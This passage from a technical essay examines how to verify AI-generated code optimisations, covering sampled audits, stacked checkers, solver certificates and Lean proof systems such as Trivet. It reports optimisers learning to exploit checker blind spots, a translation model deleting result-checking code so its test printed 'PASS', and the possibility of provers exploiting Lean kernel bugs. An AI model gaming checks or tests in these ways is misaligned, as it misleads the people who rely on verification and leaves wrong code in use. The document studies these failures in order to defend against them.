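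An audit measures how reliable the checker is on a particular optimiser's output, and reviewers don't have to read every rewrite to do this. For LLM-VeriOpt, 298 reviews would be enough to measure a false-accept share of 30 per cent to within 5 points, which would take two reviewers about 200 hours in total. The number of reviews hardly grows with the number of accepted rewrites, and even 20 million would need only 323. Reviewers' mistakes are a problem, but including some rewrites with known answers shows how common they are, and requiring a counterexample for every rejection prevents most wrongful rejections of correct rewrites.

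An audit's estimate of the false-accept share is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether reported improvements are real, but much less useful to someone who has to run the code. Suppose auditors find a false-accept share of 2 per cent and the pipeline then installs 20,000 rewrites. About 400 of them will be wrong, and the auditors won't know which ones. They can block the kinds of error they saw, such as deleted branches, but any other false accept stays in the program.

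Sampling also works badly for rare errors with severe consequences. If one rewrite in 10,000 removes a security check, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including such a case. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, perfect reviewers would have to read nearly 30,000 rewrites and find no such error. A standard from ASTM (2023) covers upper limits of this kind and allows for inspectors' misclassification rates, if these are reliably known. For critical code such as cryptography, reviewing every rewrite makes more sense than sampling.

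Finally, the audit's result goes out of date when the model changes. Retraining can shift a model's errors towards those that the checker accepts, and the reviewers' accuracy may change too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined language models that grade other models' answers. One grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on one model's biology answers but only 1.09 on another's; a sum of 1 is no better than chance. Using one set of accuracy figures for both models can make the worse one look better. Human reviewers may be more consistent, but it would be unwise to assume so without planting new rewrites for each version of the model.

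Training the model on the reviewers' verdicts would reward it for errors that both the checker and the reviewers miss. The false-accept share could then fall in a later audit by the same people partly because the remaining errors were harder for them to see.

### What a paper should report

A paper that gives a false-accept share should include:

- the version of the model and of each checker, with loop bounds, time limits and live-out rules
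- the numbers of accepted, refuted and undecided rewrites, and how the authors count programs with several accepted rewrites
- how they drew the sample, with the size of each stratum and the number reviewed in it
- the full rubric, including its definition of equivalence
- who the reviewers were, whether they had built the optimiser, what they could see and how long they took
- the table of both reviewers' original labels, along with kappa and the number of disagreements that went to a third person
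- the number of unknowns, and the result with all of them counted as correct and as wrong
- the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity on planted rewrites, or a statement that nobody measured them
- the raw and corrected false-accept shares, each with an interval and the method used to calculate it
- the result for a sample of refused rewrites
- every reviewed rewrite with its label, and a counterexample for each rejection, so that others can check the verdicts

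## Can stronger automated checks replace the human reviewer?

A sampled audit estimates how many accepted rewrites are wrong, but it leaves most of the wrong ones in the program. A check that never accepted a wrong rewrite would make the audit unnecessary. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* treats Alive2 as such a check. The paper reports no semantic violations, but the researchers used Alive2 to look for them, so any wrong rewrites that Alive2 accepted would have gone undetected.

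A team that wants more assurance than one solver provides can add other checkers, have the solver produce a proof of its answer, prove each rewrite correct in a proof assistant, or use another AI model to review the code.

### Several checkers

Take the invented optimiser from earlier, which produces 1 correct improvement and 500 wrong but faster rewrites in every 1,000 samples. A checker with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 leaves a false-accept share of one third. If a second checker misses a fraction *c* of the errors that the first has missed, then

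```
miss rate of the pair = miss rate of the first × c
```

If the two checkers' errors are unrelated, *c* is simply the second checker's own miss rate.

| Errors missed by the first that the second also misses (*c*) | Miss rate of the pair | False-accept share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unrelated errors) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 20% |
| 100% (same errors) | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |

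If the two checkers' errors are unrelated, adding the second almost solves the problem. But if a tenth of the first checker's misses come from a component that both use, the share of incorrect programs that pass both checkers is nearly a hundred times higher than if their errors were unrelated. A third checker built on the same component would not help with those errors.

SILO's two checkers shared a solver, Z3, and probably much of their code. Replacing Z3 in one of them would have protected only against solver bugs. Even two teams that share no code can copy the same mistake from the same manual. For example, any two checkers that followed Intel's old description of the shift instruction would both have been wrong.

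Training the model on rewrites that pass both checkers raises *c*, because the model learns the errors that both miss. Extra checkers also reject more correct code. If two checkers each reject 10 per cent of correct rewrites, for unrelated reasons, together they reject 19 per cent.

A solver is probably best paired with a method that runs the code, since that requires neither a description of the processor nor a formula. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug in a Rust version of code from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library. The affected routine copies bytes out of a state made up of eight-byte blocks. If a caller requests 11 bytes starting at the sixth byte of a block, the routine correctly writes the last three bytes of that block, but then writes the next block at the start of the output instead of after them. This overwrites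 the three bytes and leaves the end of the output unfilled. An AI agent found the bug when it couldn't complete a proof of correctness, and the SymCrypt team found it independently by comparing the outputs of two versions.

Tests have to reach the error, though, and SILO's rarely did.

### Making the solver prove its answer

Many solvers can back an "unsatisfiable" verdict with a certificate, a list of steps that a much simpler program can recheck. A solver that turns arithmetic into circuits ends up with a formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its conditions to hold. In this small example, lines 1 to 4 are the formula and lines 5 and 6 are the certificate:

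```
1  a or b
2  a or not b
3  not a or c
4  not a or not c
5  a                from 1 and 2
6  contradiction    from 5, 3 and 4
```

To recheck line 5, the program sets *a* to false. Line 1 then requires *b* to be true and line 2 requires it to be false, so *a* must be true. Line 3 now requires *c* to be true and line 4 requires it to be false, so no values satisfy the formula. Real certificates can be enormous, but each step is about this simple.

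The solver cvc5 can write out proofs for separate checkers. Lean goes further. It is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is a program for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes bv_decide, a Lean command for statements about fixed-width integers. The command translates the arithmetic into clauses, passes them to an outside solver, and rechecks the solver's certificate with a function. A Lean proof shows that if this function returns "true", the clauses are unsatisfiable. Lean also has a proof that the translation is correct, so the command would catch an error like Z3's with the exclusive-nor.

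The kernel is too slow to run the rechecking function on large certificates. According to Lean's documentation, bv_decide and a related command, native_decide, instead compile the function, run it, and add the result to the logic as an axiom. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the Lean developer Kim Morrison suggested telling users that they are trusting the code that checks the solver's certificate, but needn't trust the solver. Users also have to trust Lean's compiler.

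Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code allowed a false proof in Lean. When asked for part of a string starting far beyond its end, the logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole string. The researchers used native_decide to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any theorem follows. The kernel itself had no bug, and the extra axiom introduced by native_decide appeared in Lean's list of what the proof depends on. The Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days.

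Certificate checkers can also have ordinary bugs. *Keel* (2026) presents a proved certificate checker for BPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, and compares it with the unproved checker of an earlier system, BCF. Three bugs in BCF's checker let a certificate make the checker read from an invalid address, which causes a fault in the operating system. The smallest such certificate is 180 bytes long.

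*PBLean* (2026) points out that a certificate shows that constraints are unsatisfiable but not that they "correctly model the intended problem". For program equivalence, the instruction descriptions, the translation from code to formula, the loop bound and the live-out set must therefore still be trusted. If the checker that passed `smtp_is_end` paired up the wrong paths, as its log suggests, the solver correctly solved the wrong formula and could have supplied a valid certificate for it.

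A team can also prove the translation step correct. *PBLean* does this for problems about graphs and other combinatorial structures. Liao and colleagues mention AliveInLean, which uses Lean to verify the part of a checker that generates formulas for LLVM rewrites. AliveInLean still depends on the solver being correct, so it complements certificates.

### Trivet's proofs of LLVM rewrites

Trivet, the system that Liao and colleagues released in September 2026, replaces the solver with a language model that writes Lean proofs. The model can make any number of mistakes, because Trivet accepts only proofs that pass Lean's kernel.

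For each rewrite, Trivet tries to prove and refute refinement at the same time. To prove it, an ordinary program writes the theorem and an outline of the proof. The program splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can arise, and handles the cases where the old code already has it. The model, GPT-5.5, must fill the remaining gaps by showing that the two results agree and that the new code adds no undefined behaviour. Trivet accepts the proof only if the theorem and both functions are unchanged, no gaps remain and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. To refute refinement, the model proposes specific inputs, and a fixed program turns them into a proof that the rewrite fails.

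Proofs of this kind can cover loops without a bound. In one example, the old code divides *n* by *a*, then counts how many times it can subtract *b* from the result. The new code divides *n* by *a* × *b*. For *n* = 100, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the first division gives 33, and the loop subtracts 4 eight times; 100 / 12 also gives 8 when rounded down. If *x* is the number left and *q* the count so far, the model has to find a relation that stays true throughout the loop:

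```
q + floor(x / b) = floor(n / (a × b))
```

At the start, *q* is 0 and floor(33 / 4) is 8. Each subtraction raises *q* by one and lowers floor(*x* / *b*) by one, so their sum never changes. When the loop ends, *x* is less than *b*, so floor(*x* / *b*) is 0 and *q* is the answer. This argument works for any number of iterations, whereas a bounded check would cover only small quotients.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid LLVM rewrites. It proved all the valid ones and refuted 73 of the invalid ones. The remaining rewrite replaces a loop that adds *x* to a total *n* times with the product *x* × *n*. If *x* is poison and *n* is 0, the loop never uses *x* and returns 0, but the product is poison. The model failed to find this counterexample, so Trivet gave no verdict. A pipeline that rejects any rewrite without a verdict would therefore have kept the old code.

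On the 30 valid rewrites with fixed widths and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 and ran out of time on ten, even with a two-hour limit. Liao and colleagues chose half of the 30 for being hard for Alive2, so this isn't its usual success rate. Alive2 proved each of the other 15 in under a second, while Trivet typically needed about eight minutes. On the hard ones, Alive2 proved five and Trivet proved all 15. A simple example is that dividing *x* by *y*, rounding down and multiplying by *y* never gives more than *x*. At 32 bits, Alive2 failed to prove this in two hours, while Trivet proved it in under six minutes.

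The average loop-free proof took 684 seconds and cost about $1.50. At those rates, proving all 3,873 changed functions that Alive2 accepted from LLM-VeriOpt would take about 740 hours of running time and cost under $6,000. That is affordable for a finished optimiser but much too slow for a training loop that checks new rewrites at every step.

Trivet couldn't process many of those functions anyway. It handles integer instructions but not memory or floating-point numbers, and apart from a narrow class of loops, it needs code without branches. SILO's `smtp_is_end` branches and reads memory, so Trivet couldn't process it.

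Trivet also depends on a Lean description of LLVM's instructions. Liao and colleagues started from an existing description, Lean-MLIR, and added immediate undefined behaviour, assumptions about inputs and several bit operations. If they had described one of these wrongly, the kernel could accept a proof of a wrong rewrite. Alive2 has its own description, and the two tools agreed on all 49 loop-free rewrites where both reached a verdict, which provides some reassurance.

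### Proofs written along with the optimisation

In work that Ye and colleagues released in October 2026, one AI agent both optimises a function and proves the result correct. The old function *f* and the new one *f′* are written in Lean, and the agent has to prove that *f*(*x*) = *f′*(*x*) for every permitted *x*. It can change the algorithm in any way, as long as it can still prove the two functions equal.

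Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found faster versions, with proofs, for 156 of 189 functions from the Verina benchmark. The median speedup over all 189 was only 12 per cent, but some were far larger. One function finds the longest rising sequence in a list by trying every combination of elements, so each extra element can double the work. The agent's version stores partial results in a table and ran more than 4,000 times as fast. The three largest speedups came from replacing sums computed in a loop with polynomials. A proof that covers every input rules out a polynomial that matches the loop only for the first few iterations.

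Four acceptance rules prevent the agent from getting round the proof:

- It may not change any existing code, including the old function.
- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms.
- The compiled program must run the function that the proof covers, not a substitute.
- The proof may not use native_decide, so the kernel has to check every step itself.

Few everyday applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had AI agents translate 40 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. They then optimised 17 of the translations, and the agent produced 92 proved rewrites. Of 51 typical tasks, 47 ran faster, and the average improvement across all 51 was 12 per cent. But the optimised programs still took nearly seven times as long as the originals.

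The translations are also the least reliable part of the guarantee. Across the 40 programs, they passed 16,345 of the 18,642 tests that the originals pass, or 87.68 per cent. The translation of the archiving program 7zip passed only 62.74 per cent. If a translated program ignores an option that the original supports, a rewrite that also ignores it can have a complete proof of equivalence to the translation and still be wrong for anyone who expects the original's behaviour.

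The next table compares what each approach leaves in the trusted base.

| Possible source of error | SMT checker with certificates | Trivet | Ye and colleagues' rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of instructions | trusted | trusted | none needed; both functions are in Lean |
| Translation into logic | trusted unless proved | trusted | none for the Lean code; tests only for programs translated from other languages |
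| Solver | rechecked | replaced by Lean's kernel | replaced by Lean's kernel |
| Loop bound | remains | none | none |
| Property to prove | equality on a chosen live-out set, or refinement | refinement | equality with the old function |
| Later steps | depends on the level of the code | rest of LLVM, assembler and linker | Lean's compiler and runtime |

Ye and colleagues also leave out functions that read files or use the network, because Lean has no definition of what those operations do. They suggest avoiding the slow Lean versions by using Aeneas, which turns a subset of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could then prove two Rust functions equal and run them as normal Rust, but this would require trusting Aeneas.

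### Where defects in proved software have appeared

Most reported defects in machine-proved software lie outside the proofs. One example is lean-zip, a data compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems establishes that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how an AI agent attacked the library's code with the proofs removed. Over 105 million fuzzing runs exposed no memory errors in the application code written in Lean, but they did expose two other defects. One was in the archive reader, which had no proofs. It trusted the file sizes stated in an archive, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory.

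The other defect was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program. Every proof about a Lean program had assumed that this code worked. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, but when *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than it had reserved space for. Lean (2026) fixed this in April.

A verifying compiler can similarly generate incorrect code from a proved program. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* discusses fuzzing Dafny, a programming language with built-in proofs, and notes that proofs and code review both miss these errors because the source program is correct.

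Lean's kernel has also had bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running during checking could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's next release, six days later, fixed another bug with the same effect. Ramana Kumar had used this second bug to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

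Lean's manual recommends using a tool called comparator together with a separate kernel for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". Comparator checks that a proof establishes the intended statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. According to Lean's documentation, when the second kernel, nanoda, is switched on, the result is correct if at least one of the two kernels is correct.

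Comparator alone didn't stop the second July bug. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. The calculation for unrelated errors doesn't apply when someone is deliberately looking for an invalid proof that both checkers accept. Another checker, lean4lean, offers even less protection because, according to Lean's own description, it derives from the main kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

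An agent rewarded for accepted proofs could in principle learn to exploit such a bug, much as SILO learned to exploit its checkers, but this seems much less likely. SILO's exploit was an easy mistake for the model to make, while the kernel bugs required unusual constructions that a genuine proof attempt would be unlikely to contain. Developers can also fix a small shared kernel once for everyone. Still, a prover that found such a bug could "prove" any rewrite, so its proofs are worth rechecking after each kernel fix.

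### AI reviewers

Language models can review code that today's proofs can't cover. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) used language models to translate 30 programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three systems for parallel computing. Their basic check accepted a translation if it compiled, finished without an error code and didn't print a failure message. Another language model then judged the results, using the source program and the translation's output.

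Of 999 translations, 700 had passed the basic check, and the AI reviewer rejected 117 of these, or 17 per cent. The reviewer evidently found real errors that the basic check had missed, since some of the published examples are clearly wrong. One translation just filled its output with zeros, and another printed "PASS" after the model had deleted the code that should have checked the result.

Shen and colleagues report no human check of the automated reviewer's verdicts. They say it produced no false negatives, meaning that it never accepted a translation the basic check had rejected. This agreement isn't surprising, because the reviewer had instructions to treat any reported failure as final, and it doesn't show how many errors both checks missed. Neither does the reviewer's median confidence of 0.95, because its instructions specified the score for each kind of evidence.

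DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three translators, was also the reviewer. It rejected 24 per cent of its own translations that had passed the basic check, compared with 15 per cent of GLM 5.2's and 11 per cent of Kimi K2.7 Code's. These rates give no sign that it favoured its own work. But a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and without human labels nobody can tell how many it overlooked.

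The error rate, corrected for the AI reviewer's mistakes, depends heavily on how accurate the reviewer is. If it catches half of the errors and never rejects a correct translation, 33 per cent of the 700 translations are wrong. If it catches every error but also rejects a tenth of the correct translations, about 7 per cent are wrong. People could narrow this range by reading the 117 rejected translations and a random sample of 150 of the 583 accepted ones. If careful reviewers found no errors in the sample, at most about 2 per cent of the accepted translations would be wrong.

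The same question applies to T-LLM Compiler's language-model judge. An AI reviewer's approval is an opinion, and a team that relies on it has to measure its accuracy as it would a person's. But if the model rejects a rewrite and supplies an input on which the two programs disagree, anyone can check the rejection by running both programs on that input. Trivet asks its model for such inputs, and requires a proof when the model approves a rewrite. Its loop-free refutations took about a minute and cost eight cents each. Where the code allows it, asking AI for counterexamples and proofs is much safer than asking only for verdicts.

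### What people still have to read

There is a strong case for relying on proofs. SILO's version of `smtp_is_end` is not equivalent to the original, so if the proof checker's kernel and the description of the instructions are correct, no proof of equivalence exists, however the model arranges its jumps. Training can't teach a model to get such errors past this check, as it did with SILO's. Reviewers would also not need to check each proved rewrite for this kind of error, which they often miss.

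However, somebody has to confirm that the theorem is the right one. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists faults that an audit found in specifications for Lean programs, the statements of what each program should do. One specification for an encryption program described decryption instead. Another was meant to require swapping upper-case and lower-case letters, but missing brackets made the requirement empty, so a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The lean-zip theorem is also insufficient by itself, because two functions that merely copied their input would satisfy it. The library therefore needs its other theorems about the compression format.

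Optimisers have an advantage because the old program can serve as the specification. Nobody has to describe encryption in logic to prove that a faster encryption program gives the same output as the old one, but any bug in the old program will carry over to the new one. Reviewers still have to confirm that the theorem is about the code actually in use and covers every input that callers may supply.

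Equality is also too strict for much useful code. A theorem about a GPU kernel, for example, usually has to allow for differences in rounding. Ye and colleagues warn that a looser relation can let a rewrite drop behaviour that callers need. Under KernelBench's tolerance, someone could write a valid proof that a useless softmax kernel, one that returns only zeros, is acceptable for every list of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1.

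Proofs therefore change what people review. Instead of thousands of rewrites, reviewers read the theorem's template, the definition of refinement or equality, and the description of the instructions. This is far less work and allows more care, but a mistake in any of these can affect every rewrite. Sampling is still useful for testing the whole pipeline. Auditors would run the installed program alongside the original on inputs that reach the changed code, because a fault in the translation, compiler or runtime would show up in these runs and not in the proof.

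So far this applies only to code that the provers can handle. Neither Trivet nor Ye and colleagues' method can yet replace the people who read the output of an optimiser like SILO, which rewrites assembly with branches and memory accesses.
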